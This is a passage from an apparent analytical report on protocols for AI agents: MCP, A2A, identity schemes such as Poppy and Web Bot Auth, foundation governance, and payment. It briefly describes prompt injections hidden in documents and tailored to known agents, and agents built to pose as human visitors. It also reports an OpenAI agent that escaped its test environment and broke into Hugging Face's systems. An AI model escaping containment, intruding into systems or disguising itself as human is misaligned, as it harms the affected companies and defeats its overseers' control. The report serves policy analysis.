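| MCP | Every data source needs its own connector | Two Anthropic engineers | Independent |
| A2A | Agents from different vendors cannot work together | Google's experience with customers | Parallel on communication, independent on incentives |
| x402 | Agents cannot pay without a person's help | Blockchain payments | Independent |
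| ERC-8004 | Agents that are strangers have no basis for trust | Experiments in the Web3 industry | Parallel |
| OpenID Foundation's work on agents | Services cannot tell who authorised an agent | Its community group and a Stanford project | Influenced by research on delegation |

### The earlier attempt to plan

Researchers had tried to plan institutions for software agents long before 2020. In 1980 Reid Smith published the contract net, a way to share out work among computers. One machine, the manager, announces a task with a deadline and conditions for bidding. Other machines send bids, the manager awards the task to one or more of them, and the winners report back. Smith's machines were all working on the same problem, so none stood to gain from a false bid. In the 1990s another group developed KQML, a language with a fixed set of message types, so that a program could recognise a message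 as a question or an assertion before interpreting its content.

The most ambitious effort came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which began in 1996. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of three decades of such work, describes FIPA's agent communication language, in which each message type had preconditions and an intended effect. For example, an agent could "inform" another of something only if it believed that thing to be true. FIPA also standardised a directory of services and a set of interaction protocols, including a version of the contract net. In that version, the company with the Portuguese manual would send a call for proposals. Translation agents would refuse or propose a price, and the company would accept one offer and reject the others. The winner would later report success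 or failure.

Neither A2A nor MCP has a standard sequence for making an offer, accepting it and becoming bound by it. A2A gives tasks a status but leaves offers and acceptances to ordinary language. In its launch post, "negotiate" means agreeing on a format, such as video or a web form.

Electronic institutions, which researchers in Barcelona developed from the late 1990s, went further still. The researchers first modeled a Spanish fish market. The rules gave each agent a role, such as buyer or auctioneer, and fixed which messages that role could send at each stage. They also created obligations, such as requiring a buyer that won a lot to settle its bill before leaving. Every agent communicated through a software gatekeeper, which blocked any message the rules did not allow. A2A and MCP have no equivalent enforcement.

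These systems saw little use outside research and closed platforms. Petrova and colleagues attribute FIPA's failure partly to a mismatch with the web, which favours simple, self-contained requests, while FIPA's agents held long conversations that they had to track. In the Agentcities trial network, even agents that followed the standards needed extra agreements to work together. The computer scientist Munindar Singh pointed out a deeper flaw in FIPA's definition of honesty in 1998: nobody outside an agent can check what it believes, so nobody can tell when it breaks the honesty rule. Singh wanted to define messages by the public commitments they create, which are much closer to what can be used in a contract or by a judge.

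Detailed institutions for agents may still work. Petrova and colleagues think the main bottleneck was the agents, which were not capable enough to produce applications that made a complex standard worth adopting. Today's agents are far more capable, so that obstacle has largely gone. But an electronic institution still needs an operator whom everyone accepts, however capable the agents are.

Petrova and colleagues also argue that the light design of MCP and A2A is a direct response to FIPA's problems. The launch posts don't support this. Neither mentions FIPA, and Surapaneni and colleagues said they used common web standards because businesses' existing systems already use them.

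### Who decides now

Standards that began without an institutional plan can still acquire one, so it matters who can change them. When Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, the foundation's director, Jim Zemlin, promised "long-term neutrality" (Waters, *Linux Foundation Adopts Protocol for AI Agent Interoperability*). On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation, a specialised body with MCP among its three founding projects. A2A moved there in August 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) argued that A2A's backers include direct competitors, who would stay together only if none of them controlled it.

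No single company controls the foundation, but influence depends heavily on what a member pays. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page gives these terms:

| Tier | Fee for existing Linux Foundation members | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight places, all taken) | $350,000 | Guaranteed seat on the governing board and full voting rights |
| Gold | $200,000 | May nominate someone for election to a shared board seat |
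| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on headcount | May join working groups and nominate people for committees |
| Associate (non-profits, universities and government bodies) | Free | No vote and no board seat |

A small translation business new to the Linux Foundation would pay $10,000 for silver membership, equal to its profit on about 830 translations at $12 each. A university researcher with a better idea for reputation records could take part for free through an associate member, but that member would have no vote.

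The platinum members also fill the technical committee, which reviews new projects. Nalley, who chairs the governing board, works for AWS, a platinum member. Some checks limit the platinum members' influence. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings, and members at every level can join the seven working groups, which cover subjects such as identity and trust, agentic commerce, and security and privacy. MCP also has its own maintainers, who work on the text of the standard.

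In February, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) listed the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, among its new silver members. But membership doesn't necessarily bring influence. In June, Pineda (2026) wrote in *A Stronger Voice*, published on the foundation's own site, that members kept arriving with ideas for the standards but found that the route to contributing "stayed foggy".

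Since July 2026, x402 has had its own foundation, also under the Linux Foundation. ERC-8004 goes through Ethereum's public drafting process, where anyone can comment without paying, as the developers who asked about deposits and escrow did.

Cooperation among the large companies has continued to grow. *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reported that the foundation took in projects from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba in October 2026. In November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) described rivals working together on protocols because their agents need to communicate. A shared message format is easy to cooperate on because, as in the 2020 agenda's stag hunt, every company gains if the others use the same one. Refunds, incident reports and costly identities are harder because they burden some of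 the companies that would have to agree to them. The people who would benefit most, such as buyers and small sellers, have little or no say on the board.

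## Specifications for messages and delegation between agents

These rivals now share a message format, A2A, which reached version 1.0 in March 2026. It gives two agents a common way to describe a job, track it and hand over the result, but they still have almost no shared means of enforcing what they agreed.

### The translation deal in A2A

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the company's agent starts by finding the seller's agent card, a file that lists an agent's skills and address. If it knows the seller's website, it can fetch the card from a standard location there. Otherwise, it can search a catalogue of agents or use an address that someone at the company has entered.

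The card must include a name, a description, a version number, an address for messages, the file types the agent handles and at least one skill. Google Cloud's programming reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, has the same required fields. The name of the organisation behind the agent is optional, and the card has no standard field for prices, refund terms or past ratings. Sellers write their own cards, so a claim to fluent technical Portuguese is not independent evidence of the agent's ability.

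Next, the company's agent sends a message with the manual attached. A message can contain text, files, links and structured data such as a filled-in form. The seller's agent may simply reply with another message, which is enough for a quick question about the price. For the translation itself it will probably open a task, which has its own ID and one of these statuses:

| Status | In the translation deal | Can the task continue? |
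|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The seller's agent has acknowledged the job | Yes |
| Working | The seller's agent is translating | Yes |
| Input required | The seller's agent asks whether the company wants European or Brazilian Portuguese | Yes, after an answer |
| Authorisation required | The seller's agent asks for permission to upload the manual to an outside service | Yes, after permission |
| Completed | The seller's agent reports that it has finished | No |
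| Failed | The job ended in an error | No |
| Canceled | The job stopped before it was finished | No |
| Rejected | The seller's agent declines the job | No |

The seller's agent always sets the status. The company's agent can ask to cancel, but A2A doesn't guarantee that the task will stop. To follow progress, the company's agent can check the status from time to time, keep a connection open, or give the seller's agent an address for updates.

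The finished translation arrives as an artifact, A2A's term for the output of a task. Once the seller's agent marks the task as completed, the task accepts no more messages. If customers complain about the Portuguese a month later, the company's agent has to open a new task that refers to the old one, and the seller's agent can reject the new task.

The company can't see how the seller's agent did the work. The Agentic AI Foundation describes this as a basic assumption of A2A, under which a client gets no access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Competing firms can therefore work together without revealing trade secrets, but the company can't tell whether the translator passed the unreleased manual to a cheaper agent.

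### MCP and the tools behind each agent

MCP connects each agent to its own tools and data. The company's agent might use it to fetch the manual from a shared drive, and the translation agent to look up technical terms in a database. The database needs an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools and their inputs. The agent's software reads the list, the model picks a tool, and the software sends a request with the tool's name and inputs. The server returns the result. Servers can also offer documents to read and ready-made prompts.

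Until July 2026, each connection under the Model Context Protocol began with a handshake, and the server could then keep track of a session. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that the new version drops both. Each request now carries its own protocol version and client details, so any copy of the server can answer it. A server that needs to link several requests gives the model a reference to send back with later ones.

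The same release changed how tools request confirmation. The server replies that it needs input, and the agent's software resends the original request with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to have users confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data.

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes a restaurant manager's agent that reads the restaurant's stock records through MCP and orders an ingredient from a supplier's agent through A2A. The supplier's agent can suggest a substitute if the ingredient has run out. The choice of protocol depends on the kind of interaction. A translator that only takes English text and returns Portuguese could be an MCP tool, while one that asks questions, suggests changes to the job and works on it for days is a better fit for A2A.

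### What a promise amounts to

Suppose the seller's agent promises delivery by Friday for $20 and the company's agent agrees. A2A leaves offers and acceptances to ordinary language, so the main formal difference between the two messages is the sender's role, which is "user" for the side that asked for the work and "agent" for the side that does it. A third program that follows only A2A could not identify the deal, even if both agents interpreted the messages correctly.

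Under the A2A Protocol specification, an agent may reject a task even after creating it, once it decides that it "can't or won't proceed". An agent selling a service can therefore drop a task for a better-paid one without breaking the protocol's rules.

A2A has no way to record a broken promise, so the company's agent cannot mark the work as late, defective or disputed. If the seller misses the Friday deadline, the task can remain at "working". If the seller returns a blank file and marks the task as completed, the status is the same as for a perfect translation.

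The seller also controls most of the evidence. Its agent chooses which messages to save in the task's history and may purge finished tasks. Under the specification, clients should not rely on messages for critical information. The company can keep its own copies, but the standard message format has no field for a signature, so the company could not use them to prove to an outsider what the seller had promised. A judge of this dispute would have the seller's log and the company's unsigned copies, whereas the judge in the law merchant model always found out what happened.

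The exchange can still be a contract in law, just as an exchange of emails can. But cheap, automatic enforcement requires terms that software can recognise, and the two agents would have to add those to A2A themselves.

### Communication and oversight

Of the nine items in Chan and colleagues' checklist, inter-agent communication is the one A2A most clearly supplies. It does less to protect against scams and malicious prompts sent the same way. The specification requires agents to check that incoming data is valid and recommends limits on the size and rate of requests. A prompt injection hidden in a product manual can pass the validity check because both the text and the file are valid.

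A2A partly supplies oversight. An agent that needs human approval before a destructive action can pause the task with the status "authorisation required" and explain what it wants to do. The client's agent can then ask a person. If the client's agent is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain.

This differs in two ways from Chan and colleagues' idea of a layer that lets a user or another party step in before an agent acts. First, the agent doing the work decides when to ask, so a careless translator can upload the manual without asking. Second, the client's agent can grant the request itself, and a request could pass through several agents without reaching a person. The company can still limit its own agent, but it has to rely on the seller's agent to ask.

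### A gap analysis of five protocols

In June 2026 Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, asked whether groups of agents could use the existing protocols to make decisions together. Besides MCP, A2A and ERC-8004, they examined two other messaging protocols. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) had already become part of A2A by March, according to *A2A Protocol Tech Update* (2026). The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), a community project that was still separate in mid-2026, routes messages between agents without a central registry. (A different ACP, the Agent Client Protocol, connects code editors to coding agents and has a second version in preview.)

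Kang and Diponegoro looked for six things:

- Membership: rules for admitting agents to a group, removing them and giving them roles.
- Deliberation: a structured way to make claims and challenge them.
- Voting: a way to combine preferences, with rounds and a quorum.
- Dissent: a guarantee that minority views stay in the record of a decision.
- Human escalation: conditions and mechanisms for sending a decision to a person.
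- Audit: a tamper-evident log from which someone could reconstruct the decision.

They gave 2 points for full support, 1 for partial support and 0 for none. No protocol fully supported anything:

| Protocol | Membership | Deliberation | Voting | Dissent | Human escalation | Audit | Total out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A2A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
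| ACP | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| ANP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

They illustrate the gap with five agents that must decide whether a planned computer system complies with the rules. The agents would need to admit a reviewer as the group's sceptic, challenge a claim, cast sealed votes, record a dissent and refer the decision to an executive if average confidence fell below 0.6. Existing protocols can carry messages about these steps, but software that follows only these protocols can't check a vote or enforce its result.

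The zeros for voting and dissent are correct for A2A. Its eleven operations all run between one client and one server, and none collects the views of a group. ACP received its point for deliberation because Kang and Diponegoro credit it with standard messages for proposing, accepting, rejecting and making a counteroffer. If ACP did have those messages, they were not kept after the merger, since A2A 1.0 has no equivalent.

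Kang and Diponegoro gave A2A a zero for human escalation, which is wrong by their own rules. They found "no protocol mechanism" for it, but A2A's pause for human approval before a destructive action is one. A2A doesn't define when an agent must ask, so it deserves 1 point rather than 2. MCP arguably deserves a point too. Kang and Diponegoro dismissed its requests to users as a way of collecting input, but a user who is asked to approve the deletion of data is making a decision.

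The audit scores are inconsistent. MCP received a point because its sessions kept some state and its tools returned structured results, although it had no tamper-evident log. A2A received none, although its tasks have IDs and can have timestamped statuses, saved messages and outputs. The two should probably have received the same score. A month later, MCP no longer had sessions, so one of the two reasons for its point no longer applied.

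The points for membership are also doubtful. A2A earned its point mainly because agents publish cards that directories can list, but an agent can describe itself without being admitted to a group. ANP also establishes who an agent is, yet it got 0. ERC-8004's point rests partly on the idea that its reputation registry can exclude agents with low scores, but the registry only stores the scores, and whoever reads them decides what to do.

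With these changes, A2A would score between 1 and 3 and MCP between 0 and 2, so the ranking of the protocols means little. The finding that they all score very low is much more reliable.

### What the matrix leaves out

Kang and Diponegoro's six dimensions differ from the 2020 agenda, so a low score on them is not necessarily a low score on the agenda. They drew the dimensions partly from parliamentary procedure, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's work on public reasoning, and corporate standards for AI. They were thinking of companies whose many agents must reach a joint decision. Dafoe and colleagues also cared about voting, but they wrote at length about commitments, reputation and incentives between parties that may want to cheat each other.

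The matrix gives no credit for any of those. Kang and Diponegoro treat reputation as a precondition of governance and leave payment to another layer. They count enforcing norms as part of deliberation and voting, but losing an argument will not deter a cheat that expects to gain $20. An escrow service that held the company's $20 and banned dishonest sellers could score 0 out of 12, while a committee of agents that kept full minutes could score 12 and still have no way to recover the money. For a deal between two strangers, the missing offer, acceptance and record of breach matter more than the missing vote.

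Kang and Diponegoro also put A2A's move to the Linux Foundation in 2026, but Google donated it on 23 June 2025, as Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) records. They credit a May 2026 version with introducing extensions, but *A2A Protocol Tech Update* had already listed them in March.

These errors don't weaken the paper's main argument and may even strengthen it. The paper considers it significant that nobody had proposed a governance extension in the "6+ months" since A2A became public, but A2A had been public for fourteen months.

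Their forecast has weaker support. They estimated that the gap could narrow significantly within six to twelve months, and cited ERC-8004 as an example of fast progress, saying it had added reputation about six months after a paper by Hu and Rong identified the need. But Hu and Rong's paper came out in November 2025, about three months after the draft of ERC-8004, and analysed that draft. The example therefore gives no reason to expect other gaps to close quickly.

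### The case for a thin protocol

A2A's designers left most of this out on purpose. Jones and Blount argue that adding every field's rules to the core would make the protocol harder to implement and slower to change. They want each protocol to do one job precisely and let other protocols connect to it. Jones is a vice-president of the Agentic AI Foundation, so this defence comes from inside the project, but what happened to FIPA gives it some support.

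The web is a better precedent for A2A. The protocol that carries web pages doesn't define sales, ratings or refunds, yet eBay built all three on top of it. If A2A turns out the same way, marketplaces will supply the institutions and A2A will only carry the messages. Kang and Diponegoro accept that people can build governance on top of a protocol that lacks it, but they object that every application then has to build its own. In the translation deal, a seller's record on one marketplace might be unreadable on the next, so a seller with a bad record could escape it by switching marketplaces.

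Experience at Eon, a cloud data company, supports both sides. Its engineers used A2A to connect parts of an internal assistant instead of designing a separate interface for each. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, they report that A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking a question, or enough information about sources for a second person to check the answer, but that they would choose it again. Eon's agents all worked for the same company, so this is little evidence about dealings between strangers.

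A2A lets anyone publish extensions to add missing features, according to the A2A Protocol's *Extensions in A2A*. An extension can add new data, operations or rules for how a task proceeds. An agent lists the extensions it supports on its card, and each client request specifies which ones to use.

Extensions have appeared mostly where they help someone sell or run a service. That page gives four examples: personal context, timestamps, tracing and request routing. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes how the communications company Twilio adds information about delays so that a voice service can pick a fast enough agent, and how another firm adds identity checks. A2UI has published an extension for user interfaces. By August 2026 there were also two for commerce, which Jones and Blount use as their main example. The Universal Commerce Protocol adds a checkout, and AP2 adds proof that the buyer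 authorised the payment.

None of these extensions adds a way to vote, admit members to a group, record dissent or dispute a result. Nobody has to register an extension, so an obscure one might include these features, but it would be of little use to strangers who had never heard of it. The roadmap in the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* lists work on interoperability, registries, testing and security, but none on governance or disputes.

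The rules for extensions would also weaken any extension that dealt with disputes. Extensions can't add a value to the standard list of statuses, so "disputed" would have to be a note attached to a task still marked "completed", and software without the extension would recognize only the "completed" status.

Sellers have more control over extensions than buyers do. A seller's agent can require an extension and reject any buyer's agent that doesn't use it. A buyer's agent can only request one, and a seller's agent that doesn't support it may ignore the request and do the job anyway. The reply should list the extensions in use, so a buyer's agent that checks the list could notice the omission and try to cancel.

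An extension can also become official, but A2A Protocol's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance* requires a sponsor among A2A's maintainers, a production-quality implementation, evidence of interest and a majority vote of the technical committee. A2A's software libraries still don't have to include an official extension, and those that do must leave it off by default. Secure internet routing has spread slowly because each network similarly had to choose to adopt it. Adoption is easier for the checkout extension because buyers and sellers both want a sale to go through. A dispute extension would need sellers to accept complaints voluntarily, and Chan and colleagues expected merchants to resist even the reversal of a sale.

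## Specifications for agent identity and authority

A buyer with the right to dispute a translation would still need to know whom to pursue. An A2A card gives an agent's name and address, but a cheat can write a card too. Identity schemes try to fill this gap. Between them they answer four questions that are easy to confuse:

- Which software is this?
- Who runs it?
- For whom does it act?
- What may it do?

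Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Genuine software from a reputable firm can act for a thief who has stolen an employee's account, and an agent that does act for the company can lack the authority to spend $20.

### Signatures and tokens

Most of the schemes use digital signatures, which depend on a pair of matching numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. If somebody changes a price in the message from $20 to $200, the check fails. A valid signature shows that the message is intact and that the signer held the private key, but not who the signer was, so the recipient needs some other reason to connect the key with a person or business.

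Under OAuth, a user signs in at the service that holds their account and chooses what the agent may do there. The service then gives the agent a delegated access token. The service can restrict the token to some actions, let it expire or cancel it. Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it, so some schemes tie the token to a key and make the agent prove with each request that it holds that key.

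### Proving who sent a request

Websites have long recognised bots by a line of text that any sender can fake. Web Bot Auth adds a signature. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a bot signs its requests with a private key and publishes the public key at a fixed location on a domain it controls. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature, which identifies the service that sent the request but reveals nothing about the user. The operator can change the model, instructions or tools without changing the key, so the website must rely on the operator to say which software sent the request.

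Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same kind of signed request for shopping. The signature also shows the merchant whether the agent is browsing or trying to pay, and the agent can attach details that help the merchant recognise a returning customer. Visa keeps the directory of keys, so merchants can rely on Visa's choice of agents instead of judging each one themselves.

A2A lets the publisher of an agent card sign it. Before signing, software puts the card's contents into a standard order and spacing, so that cards with the same contents always produce the same signature input. In a demonstration in the Agentic AI Foundation's guide, altering the card changes its digital fingerprint. The checking software fetches the public key from an address given with the signature, so an impostor can sign a false card and supply the address of its own key. This is why *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*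 says that a mathematically valid signature isn't enough, and that whoever runs the checking software must also decide which signers to accept and how to handle revoked keys. Signatures are optional, as specification.website's *A2A agent cards* notes.

Decentralised identifiers remove the need for a central directory, and some kinds don't need a domain name. The holder creates an identifier that leads to a document containing its public keys, and others can sign statements about the identifier, such as that it belongs to a registered company. The Agent Network Protocol uses a web-based kind, in which the identifier contains a domain name and the document is hosted on that domain. ERC-8004 uses a registry on a blockchain. An identifier with no domain and no signed statements about it shows only that the same key holder has come back.

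None of this makes a new name expensive. A domain's first year can cost less than the $10 needed to deter a single theft in the translation deal, and a cheat could use the domain to rob many buyers before anyone noticed. A decentralised identifier can be free to create. A signature stops a cheat from using an honest seller's name, but the cheat can still abandon its own name and take a new one.

### Proving what a person has allowed

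MCP's authorisation rules mainly answer the last two questions. The company's agent, for example, might need to read the manual from a shared drive through an MCP server. Under Model Context Protocol (2025), an authorisation server deals with the user and issues tokens, and either the drive's operator or someone else can run it. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software, explains that each token is short-lived and works for only one MCP server. The translator therefore could not use the drive's token as evidence of who sent the order. Authorisation is also optional in MCP.

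The IETF's draft proposal *AAuth-Protocol* (2026) argues that software asking for access under OAuth has no identity of its own, because each authorisation server gives it a different identifier. Model Context Protocol (2026) partly addresses this. It discourages the older method, in which software registered separately with each server, and prefers that the software give the address of a web page describing itself. An agent can then use the same identifier everywhere, although it still writes its own description.

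The Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, covers more of the encounter between a business and a personal agent acting for one user. Meta and the customer-service company Sierra announced it on 6 October 2026, with partners including Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Until now, such an agent has usually had to sign in with the user's password and could then do anything the user could, unless the business blocked it altogether. Poppy allows levels of access in between. A hotel might let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the user signs in, and require the user's approval for a booking.

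poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), an independent comparison, says the other protocols leave open whether a customer has allowed an agent to act on an account, and how far. That is too generous to Poppy, because MCP's tokens answer the same question for tools. Poppy's addition is to carry one answer across a business's website, programming interfaces and own agent.

### The $20 job under the Personal Agent Protocol

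Suppose an employee uses a personal agent to order the translation, and the translator supports Poppy. The examples and description that the Personal Agent Protocol's official site gives would make the job go roughly like this:

1. The employee's agent fetches a file called poppy.json from a standard address on the translator's website. The file names the business and says where to sign in and which services it offers. The agent checks that the sign-in server names the translator's domain in return.
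2. The agent starts a session as a guest and asks about prices. It signs its request to start the session, so the translator can tell which personal agent it is dealing with.
3. The employee signs in on the translator's own page and lets the agent see and place orders, but not change the saved billing address.
4. The agent sends the manual and places the order. The translator checks that the agent's token allows this.
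5. The company pays by some other means, because payment is not in the core protocol.
6. The employee or the translator can later cancel the agent's access.

*Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software for the first draft that adds two protections. A token works only with fresh proof that the agent holds the right key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it. The agent also gives each business a different ID for the same employee, so two businesses, such as translators, can't combine their records by matching IDs.

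By step 4 the translator has some answer to all four questions, but it still can't tell whether the employer authorised the employee to spend $20. The employee knows only that the seller controls a website, and can't tell from that how good the seller's Portuguese is.

The parties can also dispute the approval itself. An extension that Charles implemented lets a business number each version of a proposed action, and the user approves one exact version. That would help if the translator changed the price after approval. But signed approvals were still on the roadmap in November, according to PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a summary by a Korean developer community. If the employee denies approving the order, the translator has its own records but no signature from the employee. Neely (2026) argues more broadly in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that a protocol can settle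 who gets access without settling who is responsible for an agent's mistakes.

Adoption has been quick but inconsistent. Version 1.0 came out in mid-November with more than 100 partners. Sierra said that every Shopify shop was publishing a Poppy file automatically and that Muse, Meta's personal agent, looked for one on every site it visited. On 17 November, PyTorchKR checked three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury and found files for version 0.4, which an agent built only for 1.0 can't use.

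| Scheme | Which software? | Who runs it? | For whom does it act? | What may it do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP authorisation | The software's own description | Partly, through the address of that description | The user who signed in | Yes, at one MCP server |
| Signed A2A card | The publisher's description | Whoever holds the key, if the reader trusts it | No answer | No answer; the card lists skills, not permissions |
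| Web Bot Auth | The operator's description, if any | Whoever controls the domain | No answer | No answer |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent in Visa's directory | The operator Visa has listed | Optional customer details | Partly; it separates browsing from paying |
| Decentralised identifiers | Only if someone vouches for it | Whoever controls the domain, if there is one; otherwise only if someone vouches for it | Only if someone vouches for it | Only if someone vouches for it |
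| Personal Agent Protocol | The personal agent's own description | Partly, through its published details and keys | The user who signed in | Yes, at one business |

### Identity binding, certification and running copies

In Chan and colleagues' checklist, identity binding means checking a legal identity, such as a person's or a corporation's, and then linking it to an agent or its actions. The schemes mostly supply the second step. Mercury offers banking, which requires checks on customers' identities, so a Poppy token there can be traced to a known person or company. If a translation site lets anyone open an account with an email address, the same kind of token can be traced only to a pseudonym. Chan and colleagues noted this weakness in existing sign-in systems and found no comparable system for agents that deal with each other, a gap that a signed card only partly fills.

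None of the schemes certifies how an agent behaves. If a translator signs a card promising to delete every manual after delivery, the signature proves who made the promise, but certification would require someone to check whether the translator keeps it. An independent tester could sign its findings with the same technology. The main things missing are testers that buyers have reason to trust and tests whose results still hold after an operator changes its model.

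Identifying a single running copy matters because two copies of an agent can have different users, memories and tools. Chan and colleagues compare them to separate runs of a program on one computer. If a prompt injection has taken over one copy of a shopping agent, a merchant would like to block that copy and keep serving the operator's other customers. A Web Bot Auth signature identifies the operator, so the merchant may have to block all of the operator's customers. A Poppy session identifies one user's visit, which may be close enough for a shop even though a session isn't the same as a running copy.

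In the IETF proposal *AAuth* (2026), a server manages an agent's identity and issues a separate token to each copy of the agent. The IETF proposal *AAuth-Bootstrap* (2026) points out that programs on cloud servers often already have an identity from the cloud platform, which could serve as a starting point. The IETF proposal *PACT* (2026) ties each permission to one agent session and one action, and can add an expiry date and a limit on uses.

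Sub-agents complicate this. The company's agent might hire one agent to compare translators and another to place the order, and only the second should be able to spend the $20. The translator needs proof that links the buying agent to the company through every agent in between, and that shows none of them enlarged the permission. *Agent Identity Protocol* (Singla, 2026) proposes a procedure for checking the chain of delegation, how permissions pass down it, and whether anyone has revoked them. This would address the lack of a production-ready standard that the *AI Identity* review found in April 2026.

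All of these proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them. Anyone can submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards, so the IETF's name on a draft doesn't mean it endorses the draft. Government work started late as well. The US standards agency NIST launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, and that month its cybersecurity centre published for comment a non-binding concept paper on how existing identity standards might apply to agents.

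### How many agents identify themselves

Signatures are voluntary, and a dishonest agent has little reason to sign. Signatures could still expose dishonest agents if nearly every honest agent signed, because a missing signature would then be suspicious.

Agents were far from that point in 2025. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, surveyed 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. Most had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and some were built to look like human visitors to websites. ChatGPT Agent was the only one found to sign its requests. The survey covered documentation rather than web traffic, so it can't show what share of visits carried a signature. It also predates Poppy, and the figures have probably improved since. But a merchant that treated every unsigned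 visitor as a fraud in 2025 would have turned away most honest agents too.

Companies have a commercial reason not to identify their agents, because a site can refuse an agent it recognises, as Amazon has done with Meta's, but lets in one that passes for a person. Poppy's backers hope that businesses will offer identified agents enough access to remove any reason to hide.

### Tracing an agent after the fact

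*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim et al., 2026) proposes a way to identify the account behind an agent without cooperation from the agent or its operator. Many agents send what they read to a model hosted by another company, which the paper calls the vendor. Someone harmed by an agent can see what it did but not which account is behind it. The vendor has the account and a log of what the model received, but can't see what the agent did outside the vendor's systems.

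Their example is an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed something wrong in its own test. Nobody knew where the attack came from until the two companies connected their investigations.

To close the gap, an authority such as the police or a platform's abuse team plants a marker where the agent will read it. The marker might be an odd reference code in a customer message. The authority notes when the agent read it and asks vendors to search their logs for that short period. A vendor that finds the marker can identify the session and account, then warn the customer, suspend the account or preserve evidence.

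A malicious operator could use a second program to strip out strange codes before the text reaches the model. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues build markers from the text's meaning, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone in a phone call. The agent needs that information to carry on the conversation, so removing it makes the agent worse at its job. In their experiments, detection with simple codes was almost perfect when the operator wasn't trying to evade it, and the markers based on meaning still worked when the operator was.

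The method would work better against a scam that is still running than against a single stolen payment. If the translator takes the $20 and stops reading messages, the authority has no way to plant a marker. The method also can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on its own computers, and it depends on vendors keeping logs, which some agreements with business customers rule out. Even a successful search only identifies an account, which a criminal may have opened with stolen details.

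### Privacy and the targeting of known agents

Chocron and colleagues present it as an advantage that operators don't have to register in advance or reveal themselves all the time, so most people's agents would stay anonymous until someone had a reason to look. But each search covers the records of every customer who used the vendor's model in that period, and vendors would have to keep those records in case an authority asked. The method also relies on vendors to answer only legitimate requests, because an authority could use the same procedure to unmask a journalist's research agent.

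Schemes that identify agents from the start spread the risk differently. Dina (2026) reports in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* that one Poppy session can include both the questions an agent asked as a guest and the order it placed after the user signed in. The shop may then add those questions to the customer record of a user who thought they were browsing anonymously. Using a separate ID for each business limits tracking between shops but hides nothing from the company that runs the personal agent. Neely warns that whoever sees sessions across many businesses learns patterns that no single business can see, and could use them for targeted advertising or to charge some customers more.

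The IETF's *PAP* (2026), an unrelated draft short for Principal Agent Protocol, argues that existing protocols between agents identify an agent as part of a platform rather than as a person's delegate, and that none forces an agent to disclose only what a task needs. The IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) partly addresses the disclosure problem for agent cards. The issuer signs a scrambled fingerprint of each fact, and the agent reveals only the facts it chooses. The other side can check those facts against the fingerprints without learning the rest. For example, an agent could prove which company runs it without showing a competitor its full list of skills.

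Agent identity can also help attackers. A malicious website that recognises a particular shopping agent could show it a prompt injection written for that agent's known weaknesses, while showing human visitors an ordinary page. Hiding the user's name does not prevent this, because the attacker only needs to know which agent is visiting.

Accountability doesn't always require a public name. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and release it for legal action, or that an agent could reveal only that a real person is responsible for it. Cooperation between strangers also needs a limit of one trusted pseudonym per person, which Friedman and Resnick proposed in 2001. Poppy's separate IDs protect privacy in a similar way, but they don't stop one person from opening ten accounts with the same translator and using nine of them to write reviews.

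## Specifications for payment and binding promises

Once the company's agent has found a translator and shown whom it represents, it still has to pay. x402 transfers the money itself in about a second, and the transfer can't be reversed. AP2 produces signed records of what the buyer allowed and what the seller charged for. It doesn't transfer money, as Contentbase's *What Are AP2 Mandates?* explains, so a card or some other method makes the payment. Both protocols do much more to prevent cheating by the buyer than by the seller.

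### The $20 job in x402

Web servers have long had a spare status code, 402, which means "payment required". x402 puts it to use. Following the flow in Coinbase's *How it works*, the job would go like this:

1. The company's agent sends the manual to the translator's server.
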